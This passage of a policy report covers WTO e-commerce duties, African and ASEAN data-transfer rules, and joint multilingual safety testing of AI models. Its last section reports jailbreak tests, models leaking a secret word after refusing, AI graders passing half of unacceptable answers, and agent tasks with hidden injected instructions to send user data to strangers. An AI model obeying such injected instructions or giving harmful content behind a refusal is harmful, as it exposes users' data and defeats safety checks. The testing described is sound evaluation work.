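WTO members promised in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded films and software. They usually renewed this moratorium every two years. It was a political commitment, so no government could bring a WTO case over a breach. Jose recounts that members never agreed on what it covered. Indonesia, with some support from India and South Africa, thought it applied only to the signal, which would leave governments free to charge duties on the film itself. The United States and many others thought it applied to the content too. Their reading would probably also cover a foreign AI model's answer to a nurse in Nairobi.

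Several developing countries saw the promise as a growing cost, because they could charge duty on a crate of DVDs but not on the same films sent over the internet. Rashmi Banga, an economist then at UNCTAD, estimated in 2019 that developing countries could be losing about $10 billion a year in tariff revenue. That figure assumes each country charges the highest tariffs that WTO rules allow it, which are often well above its actual tariffs. In a 2022 paper for the South Centre, she put their loss at $56 billion for 2017 to 2020. She took 49 kinds of product that used to cross borders physically, estimated how much of that trade had moved online, and applied tariffs to it.

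OECD economists calculated in 2023 that the revenue forgone averaged about 0.1% of government revenue. This is closer to the $10 billion estimate than it looks, because $10 billion spread over more than a hundred countries is also a small part of their combined revenue. The argument is more about the alternatives. In 2019 the think tank ECIPE estimated that if India taxed digital imports and other countries responded in kind, India would lose 49 times as much in GDP as it collected in duties. That ratio depends heavily on the assumption of retaliation. A more practical objection is that value-added tax (VAT) on electronic commerce could raise up to 2.5 times as much as tariffs at current rates, according to a study cited by Third World Network, an advocacy group usually critical of the WTO's digital agenda. About 101 countries already charge VAT or a similar tax on online sales from abroad.

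If a clinic pays $100 a month for a foreign diagnostic model, a 10% duty brings in $10 and a 16% VAT brings in $16. But the VAT also applies to a local company selling a rival model, so it gives that company no advantage. This is the main reason for governments that want to protect a young AI industry to prefer a duty. The clinic would pay for that protection, and small countries have few customers to support the protected company.

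A weak tax office is a poor reason to charge duties on digital products, although some governments prefer duties for that reason. A customs office would also have to find out who sold what to whom, and then decide where the product came from. Its origin can be hard to decide when, for example, a developer trains a model in California and runs it in Ireland for a customer in Kenya. Jose reports that no WTO member had ever charged a duty on digital products. Indonesia created a tariff heading for digital goods in 2018 but set the rate at zero.

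### Yaoundé and after

Ministers had to decide at their conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, in late March 2026 whether to renew the moratorium. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) describes this as "just about the only decision on substance" before them. The United States first asked to make the moratorium permanent, then to extend it until the end of 2030. Brazil and Türkiye offered the customary two years. Brazil had proposed keeping the moratorium until the next conference while members studied it in more depth. The ministers reached no agreement, and the moratorium lapsed.

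India was not the main obstacle, despite its long hostility to the moratorium. Its commerce minister, Piyush Goyal, questioned a permanent ban, but Indian officials then indicated that they would accept a two-year extension, diplomats told Gulf Today (*India signals shift on e-commerce tariff moratorium*, 2026). Jagota (2026) reported in *Open for longer e-comm moratorium at WTO* that by early April India was willing to accept a longer one. Türkiye dropped its opposition in May, which left Brazil alone against a four-year extension.

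The United States and 18 other members then promised one another not to charge the duties, according to Reuters' *19 members of the WTO, including US, agree among themselves* (2026). By September the group had 25 members, including the European Union, Mexico and Malaysia. The promise covers the transmitted content as well as the signal that carries it. Jose warns that it lacks the usual exceptions, so a developing country that joined might give up more freedom than it would under the Agreement on Electronic Commerce. That agreement has exceptions and requires a review of its duty ban in the fifth year.

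Kenya belongs to neither group. No WTO commitment now stops it from charging duty on a foreign AI subscription, though the practical difficulties remain.

### A WTO agreement, or only an agreement at the WTO?

Participants wanted to make the Agreement on Electronic Commerce part of WTO law by adding it to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty. This requires consensus, so a single objection can block it. Seven members raised objections or reservations in February 2025, according to IISD's *Digital Trade and the WTO* (2025), and a second request failed that December. The participants therefore adopted interim arrangements in Yaoundé, under which the agreement would bind its parties before the other members agree to add it to Annex 4. The arrangements copy the WTO's dispute procedure and add arbitration for appeals, since the WTO's appeal body cannot hear cases.

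The agreement enters into force 30 days after the 45th acceptance. The European Union's acceptance counts as 27, one for each member state. (Sources give 66 or 67 participants, depending on whether they count the EU as well as its members.) The other 39 participants are too few to reach 45 on their own, so the timetable depends on the EU. If the EU accepts, 18 of them must also accept. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the conclusion of the Agreement* (2026) started the EU's approval process in July, but the European Parliament has to consent.

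India and Pakistan challenged the arrangements in the General Council, the body that runs the WTO between ministerial conferences. Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the Director-General, had agreed to act as depositary, the official who receives and records governments' acceptances. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, sets out India's written questions. India argued that the founding treaty gives the Director-General this role only for WTO agreements. It asked how staff could serve a treaty that the full membership had not approved, when the founding treaty forbids them to take instructions from an outside authority. It also asked whether the agreement's new committee, which is to report to the General Council every year, would be a WTO body.

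Pakistan objected that the participants were using the WTO without consulting its other members, and that this would prejudge separate talks on WTO reform. It did not object to the content of the agreement. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that other members, including Brazil and the United States, also expressed doubts at the July meeting. Several of the doubters normally support agreements among only some members but found the legal and institutional status of this one unclear. The United States told the meeting that it was "not a WTO agreement".

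The participants replied that no WTO rule prevents members from applying a treaty among themselves before the WTO adds it to Annex 4. The EEAS's *EU Statement at the General Council, 14-15 July 2026* (2026), from the EU's diplomatic service, adds that the agreement imposes no obligations on non-participants and remains open to them. Okonjo-Iweala said her role was consistent with international law and WTO practice, that the agreement used few staff resources, and that members had to settle the larger institutional questions.

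She has the better case on the depositary role. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties expressly allows the chief administrative officer of an international organisation to act as a depositary, and the job is largely clerical. India's case is stronger on staff and money. Kanth (2026) reported in September that India had questioned a budget of 1 million Swiss francs for servicing the agreement, apparently without getting an answer. Members that rejected the agreement contribute to the WTO's budget, and the lack of a rule against charging them for this work is a weak reason to do so.

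The autumn meetings settled none of this. The coordinators circulated written replies to India on 24 September. In October the United States again denied that the Director-General had authority to act as depositary, and the EU again disagreed, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is 'overloaded'* (2026). The meeting also ended without a decision on the lapsed moratorium, as Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reported. On 30 November Okonjo-Iweala said that no negotiating area had returned to substantive talks. The next ministerial conference is due in 2028, according to the WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026).

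Ratification continues in the meantime. Participants hope to bring the agreement into force by mid-2027, according to the logistics company Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026). Switzerland is consulting the public until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, *WTO*, 2026).

### Source code and the regulator

The agreement has no article on AI, but a future version could affect AI safety because the parties have reserved the right to negotiate on issues left unresolved in the earlier talks. Source code may be the most important of these for regulators. The usual clause protecting it resembles the one in Indonesia's agreement with the United States, which has an exception for specific investigations. Companies have good reason to want this protection, because an official who receives the code could pass it to a domestic competitor.

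| What a regulator might ask for | What it could learn | Effect of the usual clause |
|---|---|---|
| Access through the customer interface | How the model answers chosen questions | None |
| Source code | How the software trains and runs the model, and how some safeguards work | Barred as a condition of sale, allowed in a specific investigation |
| The model's weights | How the model behaves when the regulator runs and examines it privately | Unclear |

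For a modern AI model, the code is often less informative than the weights, because developers can use much the same code to train two models that behave very differently. A clause that protects only the code might therefore do little harm to safety testing, but one that also protects the weights might do more. Indonesia's agreement does not make clear whether the weights are covered.

Timing is a bigger difficulty. The exception would let the health regulator demand the code of a medical model that had recommended a dangerous dose, but it is much less clear that it covers routine checks of every medical model before launch. The EU's AI Act would probably fit within the exception, because authorities can demand a high-risk system's source code only if they give reasons, and only after documents and other tests have proved insufficient. A country with fewer engineers might prefer a simple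 rule requiring disclosure before sale, but the clause prohibits that kind of rule.

Testing through the customer interface avoids the legal problem but sends the test questions, such as the Nairobi clinic's two hundred notes, to the developer. The developer could then spoil the test by training on them. A regulator that could run the weights on its own machines would avoid this risk. Restricting access to the weights can therefore weaken a country's control over its own test data, even where the clause does not mention data. Negotiators could reduce the conflict by extending the exception to routine pre-launch inspections and requiring regulators to keep what they receive confidential.

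The WTO could also help in less contentious ways. Members already must notify one another of many technical requirements for goods, and WTO rules encourage them to use international standards and accept each other's test results. Similar practices for AI services would spare a small developer from repeating the same safety test in thirty countries. A rule on data flows could include an explicit right to send test material and incident reports abroad for safety purposes, with protection for patients.

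The WTO has no staff who test AI models and no procedure for circulating confidential warnings. Its dispute panels can rule on whether a safety law restricts trade more than necessary, but they cannot order a government to adopt one, and a case takes many months at best. The WTO also needs consensus to renew a two-year promise on customs duties, so it is unlikely to keep testing rules up to date with new models. If the agreement enters into force in mid-2027, its first general review will be due by mid-2029.

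## Regional rules in Africa and Southeast Asia

African and Southeast Asian governments have tried to write the common data rules that WTO members could not agree on. The African Union (AU), with 55 member states, has a convention on personal data in force and a digital trade protocol that still needs ratifications. The 11 members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) signed a binding digital economy agreement on 14 November 2026, and it should take effect in May 2027. National law still governs most data transfers in both regions.

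### Africa's convention, policy framework and trade protocol

African Union leaders adopted the Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, known as the Malabo Convention, in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in 2014. It needed 15 ratifications to enter into force, which took until June 2023. The first 15 states to ratify included Ghana, Rwanda, Senegal and Zambia, but not Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria or South Africa, which attract most of the continent's technology investment.

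The convention requires each party to pass a data protection law and set up an independent authority. Nobody may send personal data outside the AU unless the receiving country protects it adequately or the sender first applies to the national authority for permission. Transfers between AU members face no such restriction, even when the receiving state has not ratified the convention. For example, the convention would not stop a Rwandan hospital from sending records to Liberia, which has no national privacy law. When it was drafted, most African states had not yet passed the laws that would justify treating all AU members as safe destinations for data.

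The AU Data Policy Framework, which AU ministers endorsed in 2022, is a set of non-binding recommendations. It urges governments to ratify the Malabo Convention, sort data into common categories of sensitivity, and build a mechanism for moving data within Africa. It also urges them to strengthen their own control over data, and leaves each government to decide how to combine that control with data flows between African countries.

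The digital trade protocol would be much more demanding. It is part of the African Continental Free Trade Area (AfCFTA), under which African states are lowering barriers to trade with one another. AU leaders adopted the protocol in 2024 and its eight annexes, including one on data transfers, in February 2025, according to Biometric Update's *AU Protocol on Digital Trade expected to boost DPI in Africa*. Each party must let data, including personal data, cross its border for digital trade, and may not force businesses from other parties to keep their computers in its territory. A government can depart from these rules for a legitimate public purpose or essential security, but its restrictions must not discriminate arbitrarily or go further than necessary.

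These rights belong to a "person of a State Party". The African Union's *Protocol to the AfCFTA Agreement on Digital Trade* limits that term to people and companies with substantial business operations in a party's territory. An American cloud company with only a postal address in Lagos would not qualify, though a large Nigerian subsidiary might.

| Instrument | Status | Rule on transfers |
|---|---|---|
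| Malabo Convention | In force since June 2023, with at least 15 parties | Restricts transfers out of the AU, but not between its members |
| AU Data Policy Framework | Endorsed in 2022, not binding | Recommends freer movement within Africa, with stronger national control |
| AfCFTA digital trade protocol | Adopted in 2024, needs 22 ratifications | Requires parties to allow transfers for digital trade, with exceptions |

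The number of states that have ratified the protocol is unclear. In March 2026, the University of Cape Town's *Trade Talks Africa* (2026) reported that 22 countries were "yet to sign" it, but 22 is also the number of ratifications required, so the newsletter may have confused the two. In May, Creamer Media's *AfCFTA shifts from treaty architecture to operational trade system amid persistent frictions* (2026) still described entry into force as yet to come. In July, ministers and officials met in Lagos to discuss implementing the protocol, according to the AfCFTA Secretariat's *AfCFTA Digital Trade Forum Closes in Lagos with Eight Calls to Action* (2026). *The Legal and Operational Architecture of the AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade* (Ladan, 2026) describes a unified legal architecture across 54 countries, but the protocol will bind only those that ratify it.

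The convention restricts transfers out of Africa and the protocol frees transfers within it, so they conflict less than their different aims suggest. National law is a bigger obstacle. Rwanda requires organisations to store personal data in the country unless they hold a certificate that allows storage abroad, and Kenya has a storage rule for health data. If either country ratified the protocol, another party could challenge its rule as stricter than necessary.

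The differences in membership also leave a gap. A Rwandan company could send data to Kenya without meeting the convention's export test, because Kenya is in the AU. The Kenyan recipient could then send it to the United States under Kenyan law, because the convention does not bind Kenya. Rwanda could close the gap by setting its own conditions on onward transfer, but it would then be relying on national law again.

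Okolo, Abiero and Musoni, in *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, find that African countries have made uneven progress on data protection and AI strategies, and that governments have paid too little attention to how the two depend on each other. They also trace the influence of the European Union, the United States and China on African rules. A small office in an African government may therefore have to reconcile a European-style privacy law, an American health agreement and a continental trade protocol.

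### ASEAN's agreement and its contract clauses

ASEAN began negotiating its Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in September 2023. Ministers announced in October 2025 that they had substantially concluded the talks, and officials settled the last issues in Manila in May 2026, according to ASEAN (2026). Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, reports that the agreement enters into force 180 days after signing, which would be about 13 May 2027. It will replace a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce, under which members agreed to reduce barriers to data flows but kept those flows subject to national law.

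The new data article's requirements are harder to establish. techUK, a British trade association, noted in *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* that ASEAN had not published the text by mid-2026. Liang (2026) reports in *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact* that civil society groups were still asking for it in September. techUK expected the agreement to ban only "unnecessary" data localisation and to provide for mutual recognition in data protection.

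The effect of such a ban would depend on who decides what is necessary. Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO (2025), expected DEFA to copy the broad exemptions in the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, a trade pact between ASEAN members and several neighbours, including China and Japan. Under that pact, each government judges whether its own data restrictions serve a legitimate public purpose, and others cannot dispute a measure that it says protects its essential security. If DEFA used the same wording, Indonesia could require hospitals to keep patient data in the country, and Singapore would have little ground to object. The African protocol would then impose a stricter duty than DEFA to allow data transfers abroad, despite the AU's emphasis on data sovereignty.

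Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, stressed the signed agreement's flexibility. Countries ready to let data flow in a particular sector can start together, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security, and others can join later. This makes agreement easier between Singapore and much poorer members such as Laos. The first projects Gan mentioned were digital payments, business identities and electronic trade documents. A company may still face different rules in every member state, however, and ERIA's *ASEAN Data Governance* recommended something as basic as a shared, regularly updated collection of those rules.

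Civil society groups had objected to the secrecy well before the signing. The Foundation for Media Alternatives' *ASEAN civil society urges transparency and public engagement* records their fear that the agreement would put data flows ahead of privacy and weaken governments' power to audit source code. Nobody outside the talks could check whether the negotiators had dealt with either concern, which is a weakness in an agreement meant to build trust.

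In 2021, ASEAN's digital ministers approved model contractual clauses, the region's version of standard contractual clauses, which companies can use without waiting for DEFA. One set is for a recipient that handles data on the sender's instructions, such as a cloud company, and the other is for a recipient that decides for itself how to use the data. The recipient promises to keep to the stated purpose, protect the data, report breaches, and return or delete the data when the contract ends. Companies can adapt the clauses to national law and choose whether to add rights that patients or customers could enforce themselves.

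ASEAN's model contractual clauses for data transfers are voluntary and do not override any member's law. Singapore's regulator accepts them as a basis for transfers, but Vietnam also requires the sender to file an assessment with the authorities. ASEAN and the European Commission have published a guide to help companies compare the clauses with the EU's own, but signing one set does not satisfy the other.

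ASEAN has issued similar soft rules for data centres. TechNode Global reports that ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed a Malaysian-led framework on cross-border cloud computing, with common principles for hosting data in one member state for users in another. This could help countries with few data centres, if their laws allow them to use a neighbour's.

### Do different rules reach the same result?

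*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) argues that countries can work together on AI without adopting the same laws, because different institutions can do the same job, which it calls functional equivalence. Its evidence is 327 policy documents from 2015 to 2024: 99 from the AU, 85 from ASEAN, 72 from the Asia-Pacific economic forum APEC and 71 from the G20. A language model sorted the documents by theme, and the researchers checked the quotations by hand.

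All four groups prioritised the same ten themes, but their methods differed. To reduce bias in AI, for instance, the AU promised datasets that represent African cultures, while ASEAN favoured fairness safeguards when companies deploy a system. The three researchers conclude from this that the outcomes converge.

The paper's evidence does not support that conclusion, because policy documents record what governments intend. The themes are also so broad that any international forum would probably include "digital transformation" or "international cooperation". The paper presents the four groups as a global majority outside great-power rivalry, representing 62% of the world's GDP, but that figure is APEC's, and its members include the United States and China.

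A hypothetical transfer in each region can show how these rules apply in practice. In February 2027, a hospital in Kigali and a hospital in Jakarta each want to send 200 patient notes to a university laboratory in another country in their region, which would use them to test a medical chatbot. The names have been removed, and local doctors have added the correct diagnoses. The Rwandan notes would go to Nairobi and the Indonesian ones to Singapore. By then, Indonesia's deadline for complying with its new data regulation will have passed, but DEFA will not yet have taken effect.

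For the hospital in Kigali, the Malabo Convention does not limit sending patient notes to another AU state, but it requires the national authority to approve research on health data. Rwandan law requires the hospital either to show the authority that it has proper safeguards or to rely on another ground for the transfer, such as the patients' consent. If the laboratory wants to keep the notes on its own server, the hospital also needs the certificate for storage abroad.

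The hospital in Jakarta will face the same obstacles as the online pharmacy that wanted to use an American cloud company, unless Indonesia's data protection authority has started work by then. *New data rules could unlock cross-border data flows* (Juwita, 2026) reports that enforcement is on hold until the president approves the authority. The hospital could sign ASEAN's clauses with the laboratory, but they may not count as a binding safeguard. Unlike the pharmacy, it could fall back on consent, because it needs only one transfer, but it would then have to notify the authority, which may not exist yet.

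| | Kigali to Nairobi | Jakarta to Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Regional rule | Approval for health research, but no limit on the transfer itself | Contract clauses, if both sides choose them |
| Who can stop the transfer beforehand | Rwanda's data protection authority | No specialised authority until Indonesia creates one |
| What limits the laboratory | Kenyan privacy law and any contract | Singaporean privacy law and the contract |
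| Where a patient can complain | The Rwandan or Kenyan regulator | Singapore's regulator, or the courts |

Both laboratories could probably get the notes, and both would have to protect them and use them only for a stated purpose. Turobov and colleagues are right to that extent. However, an official in Kigali can examine the plan and refuse it, while the hospital in Jakarta largely decides for itself whether its safeguards are good enough. A contract can replace a regulator's permission as a legal basis, but then the hospital has to enforce it.

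The African trade protocol might not change much for Kigali even if it were in force, because its transfer rule covers digital trade and an unpaid safety test by a public university may not count as trade. A company selling the same test would have a stronger claim to be covered. Under both regions' rules, the hospital would also have to negotiate for a copy of the results.

*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) used more than 68,000 data points from 135 countries to examine whether governments carry out the AI policies they announce. Where a country had an active framework on a topic, the index found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases overall and 45% in the global South. Binding instruments covered 22% of cases in the South and 58% in the North. The index covers AI policy in general, not data transfers, so it cannot show how either hospital's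 patients would fare. It does provide some evidence that the form of a rule matters. A voluntary standard can work as well as a law if a capable body promotes and checks it, but only 28 of the countries had an independent oversight body for AI.

### Regional bodies for AI safety

ASEAN's leaders created the ASEAN AI Safety Network in a declaration at their Kuala Lumpur summit on 26 October 2025. The declaration expresses interest in the benefits of AI and a wish to reduce its risks (ASEAN, 2025). The network is meant to collect expertise, guide policy and spread good practice, in support of ASEAN's existing committees on digital policy and AI governance, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) also lists research and work with industry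 and foreign partners among the network's tasks.

Malaysia's digital minister said in January that the ASEAN AI Safety Network's secretariat will be in Kuala Lumpur (Bernama, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur*, 2026). As of early December, there was no public sign of a budget, staff or a completed model test. Judging by its announced tasks, the network looks more like a forum for officials than an AI safety institute.

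It could still be useful without a large laboratory. Indonesian and Malay are close enough for testers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Brunei and Singapore to share much of their material. Four small teams could build one good set of questions about medical advice or fraud, keep it secret, and run it on every new model. They would have to agree on who holds the questions and who sees the answers. If volunteers wrote the questions from scratch, the questions would contain no patient data and would avoid most of the transfer problems that the Jakarta hospital faces.

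The AU adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024 but does not appear to have set up a comparable safety body. Kenya takes part in joint tests of AI models through the International Network, but only as an individual country. The Swahili-speaking countries of East Africa have the same reason to share test material as the Malay-speaking countries of Southeast Asia, and fewer staff to do the work separately.

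### Do blocs bargain better?

Developing states often hope to get better terms from foreign governments and companies by negotiating together. Whether this works depends partly on what they are selling. Suppose a company wants Swahili recordings to train a voice assistant. Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda each have a suitable collection that would cost $1 million to prepare, and the company would pay up to $10 million for any one of them. If the three countries negotiate separately, the company can make them compete, and the price falls towards $1 million. If they agree to sell only as a group, they might charge $7 million, prepare one collection and make $2 million each.

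However, the group could easily break up, because the company would gladly pay Tanzania $4 million in a separate deal, and Tanzania would earn $3 million instead of $2 million. If the company needed the accents of all three countries, each would already have a veto, and negotiating together would add much less. Health data from one country can sometimes be replaced with data from another. A developer training a general medical model can often choose among countries, but only Uganda can supply timely reports of an outbreak in Uganda.

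Southeast Asia's tariff talks show how easily a group can split. After the United States announced its tariffs in April 2025, ASEAN's economic ministers jointly promised not to retaliate, but the members then negotiated separately. That summer Washington set the same 19% rate for Cambodia, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and Thailand. Indonesia promised to recognise American data protection but got no lower a general rate than the Philippines, which had announced no such promise. This fits the argument for joint bargaining but does not prove it, because Washington might have imposed a higher tariff on a bloc that refused.

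The separate deal could also work against ASEAN's own project. If Indonesia ratifies its agreement with the United States, the Jakarta hospital will find it easier to send its notes to a laboratory in California than to one in Singapore, unless Indonesia also recognises Singapore's privacy law. DEFA's expected system of mutual recognition might correct this, but only once members start using it.

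Singapore has done well negotiating on its own. It has digital economy agreements with Australia and Britain, listed in the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Digital Economy Agreements (DEAs)*, and was the first ASEAN country to make one with the European Union. In the European deal, both sides promised to let businesses transfer data, according to GovInsider's *EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement to secure data flows*. But Singapore is rich, has an experienced regulator and hosts many of the companies that want data to flow, so its success is weak evidence of what Laos or Timor-Leste could get alone. Its separate agreements may help the others, since it takes the ASEAN chair in 2027 and plans to push for easier data flows and shared AI tools, according to Baharudin's (2026) *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows*.

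ASEAN does negotiate as a group on trade in general. In October 2025 it signed an upgraded trade agreement with China, which its secretary-general cited at the opening of a joint centre for the AI industry (ASEAN, 2026). The agreement shows that joint negotiation is possible, but not that it gets members better terms, because nobody can observe what each would have got alone. African governments split over the American health agreements, but they made a joint proposal on vaccines at the World Health Organization that was more ambitious than anything in those agreements. Other WHO members have not accepted it.

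Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, argues in a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues that AI rules in the global South often stay non-binding because governments depend on technology they cannot replace. On this view, they lack bargaining power more than legal skill. He recommends cooperation among developing states, which makes sense if dependence is the problem, but states that all rely on the same few suppliers are still dependent when they act as a group. Also, neither the AU nor ASEAN can bind its members to a data agreement without their consent, or stop a member from making its own.

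Some deals also have to be made country by country. The European Union could not have held its adequacy talks with the African Union (AU) as a whole, because AU members range from states with active regulators to states with no privacy law.

A more modest form of cooperation would suit both regions. Governments could agree on minimum terms for any deal that lets foreigners train or test AI on their people's data, such as deletion of the copies, a share of the income and a right to see test results. Each could then negotiate alone without having to start from the other side's template, as many did in the American health agreements. ASEAN's model clauses already work this way for companies. A state under enough pressure could still drop the minimum terms, but if it published the deal, its neighbours and citizens could see what it had given up.

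## Joint testing of AI models by the International Network

The International Network, a group of ten AI safety institutes and similar government bodies, ran three joint testing exercises between November 2024 and July 2025. Kenya is its only African member. The institutes found that AI models often follow safety rules less reliably outside English, and that models used as automatic graders miss many of the failures. They ran the tests without sending personal data abroad. They have published no network-wide exercise since.

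### Ten members and a new name

Governments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 declared that they intended to cooperate on the science of AI safety. The network built on that declaration and first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *First meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which was the first chair.

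The network is based on a mission statement rather than a treaty, so members are not obliged to test a particular model or publish what they find. The American standards agency, NIST (2024), published parts of the statement in a fact sheet on the launch. The members wanted to test models, agree on how to interpret the results, and share the benefits of AI with "countries at all stages of development". The United States also set aside $3.8 million through USAID for AI safety work in poorer partner countries, but the Trump administration dismantled USAID soon afterwards.

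The fact sheet does not explain how the founders chose one another. Kenya's unusually active AI diplomacy is a more likely reason for its seat than its computing power. Its special envoy for technology, Philip Thigo, was already a member of the United Nations' AI Advisory Body when he represented the country in San Francisco, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*.

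In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the name change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The trade publication MLex headlined its report "renamed without 'safety'".

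The American institute had already dropped "safety" from its name and become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026 NIST said the aims of American participation included practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence" (NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026)). This differs considerably from the 2024 mission statement. The technical programme has changed less than the language around it. Members agreed in San Diego on points including testing models across languages and cultures, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

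The network's membership has not changed either. The same ten members met in Seoul in July 2026. Kenya is still the only African Union state in the network, and India, Brazil and Indonesia remain outside it.

### The pilot of November 2024

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Two unnamed models for leakage and fraud, two for cybersecurity |
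| Languages | 14, in one of three tests | 10 | 9, for leakage and fraud |
| Test items | Three public benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language, plus two public cybersecurity benchmarks |
| Grading | Automatic scoring | One AI model and human annotators | For leakage and fraud, two AI models and human annotators |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the pilot. Each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, on public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One had primary-school maths problems and another had reading questions, some of them unanswerable. The institutes knew these two were probably too easy for the model, but they wanted to find out whether three laboratories running the same test would get the same score.

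*A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), from the Singapore AI Safety Institute, reports that the model scored 96.4% on the maths problems in the American team's tests and 89.9% in Singapore's. The teams exchanged code and output logs and traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long they let the model write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

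The gap on the reading test was wider and was not caused by a bug. Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7, on a scale that combines how much of the right answer the model gives with how little else it includes. The Americans had written more detailed instructions and asked the model to reason step by step. If a regulator had set a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed only in the American test.

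Only the American institute ran the third benchmark, which covered fourteen languages. The model did best in English and far worse in Swahili and Yoruba. The test itself may have caused part of that gap, because the worked examples in the prompts were always in English. The members concluded that they needed native speakers.

### Ten languages

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the network's second joint testing exercise. Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

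The test prompts came from three public datasets. A complete set had 100 prompts each about violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property, 148 about private or sensitive information, and 251 jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts, mostly by machine, with native speakers correcting the output. A third AI model then graded each answer as acceptable or not, and staff at the institutes graded the answers in their own languages. Where the two grades differed, the human grade counted.

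On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. Every language scored within about 10 to 15 percentage points of English. The models did worst on jailbreaks, and in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. English was not always the safest language, and on privacy it scored about 8 points below the highest-scoring language for one model and 14 points for the other.

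The Kenyan team wrote the Kiswahili chapter. The two models' scores differed by up to 31 points in some categories, so how safe AI is in Kiswahili depends on the model. Some replies drifted into English, repeated the question or answered a different one. Some gave part of a harmful answer before refusing the rest, and in one type of failure the model said it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Tests in Farsi and Telugu, which also have relatively little digital text for training, produced similar nonsense.

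Translation also caused problems. Canada's team found that one prompt, meant to test respect for copyright, asked about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a model would have done nothing wrong by helping. Vij and colleagues also caution that most results came from a single run and that few people checked each language.

### What a disagreement rate hides

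Paying people to grade answers is expensive, so the institutes tested whether the grading model could replace them. The model disagreed with human graders on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and no more than 5% in Kiswahili.

It may be misleading, for two reasons. One is that annotators in this exercise could see the grading model's verdicts, as the Japanese team pointed out, and a tired annotator with a borderline answer may simply go along with the verdict on the screen. The other is that a low disagreement rate can coexist with a poor record on the answers that matter. Japan's figures for 400 answers from one model show how:

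| | People: acceptable | People: unacceptable |
|---|---:|---:|
| Grading model: acceptable | 319 | 40 |
| Grading model: unacceptable | 0 | 41 |

$$\text{disagreement}=\frac{40}{400}=10\%\qquad \text{unacceptable answers missed}=\frac{40}{81}\approx 49\%$$

The grader's judgments matched people's nine times out of ten, but it still passed half of the unacceptable answers. This table counts only whether an answer was acceptable; the grader also misjudged many refusals. Across languages, it most often erred on answers that opened with a warning and then supplied the harmful content. In Kiswahili, it did not class a reply beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal.

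### Agents, data leakage and fraud

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI models that act through software tools, for example by reading files or sending emails. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on data leakage and fraud, and Britain led a separate strand on cybersecurity.

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes 156 tasks that the institutes translated from English into eight languages. This time they included Hindi and left out Cantonese and Malay. Kenya wrote ten of the tasks, on phishing, impersonation and other fraud. The agents used simulated tools, so they sent no real money or messages.

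In 93 tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful, and only an outright refusal counted as a pass. In 38, an ordinary request led the agent to a file or web page containing a hidden instruction, such as an order to send the user's data to a stranger. In the other 25, the request was innocent but easy to mishandle, for example because the recipient shared a name with someone else in the address book.

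Across the nine languages, a large closed-weight model passed about 46% of the tasks and a smaller open-weight model about 23%. These scores are much lower than those for chat in February, though the models and tasks were different. They also reflect competence as well as safety, because an agent that broke down halfway through a harmless task failed it. Breakdowns affected about 30% of harmless tasks in English.

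The report's language chapters allow a closer comparison of English, as graded by Japanese staff, with Kiswahili, as graded by Kenyan staff:

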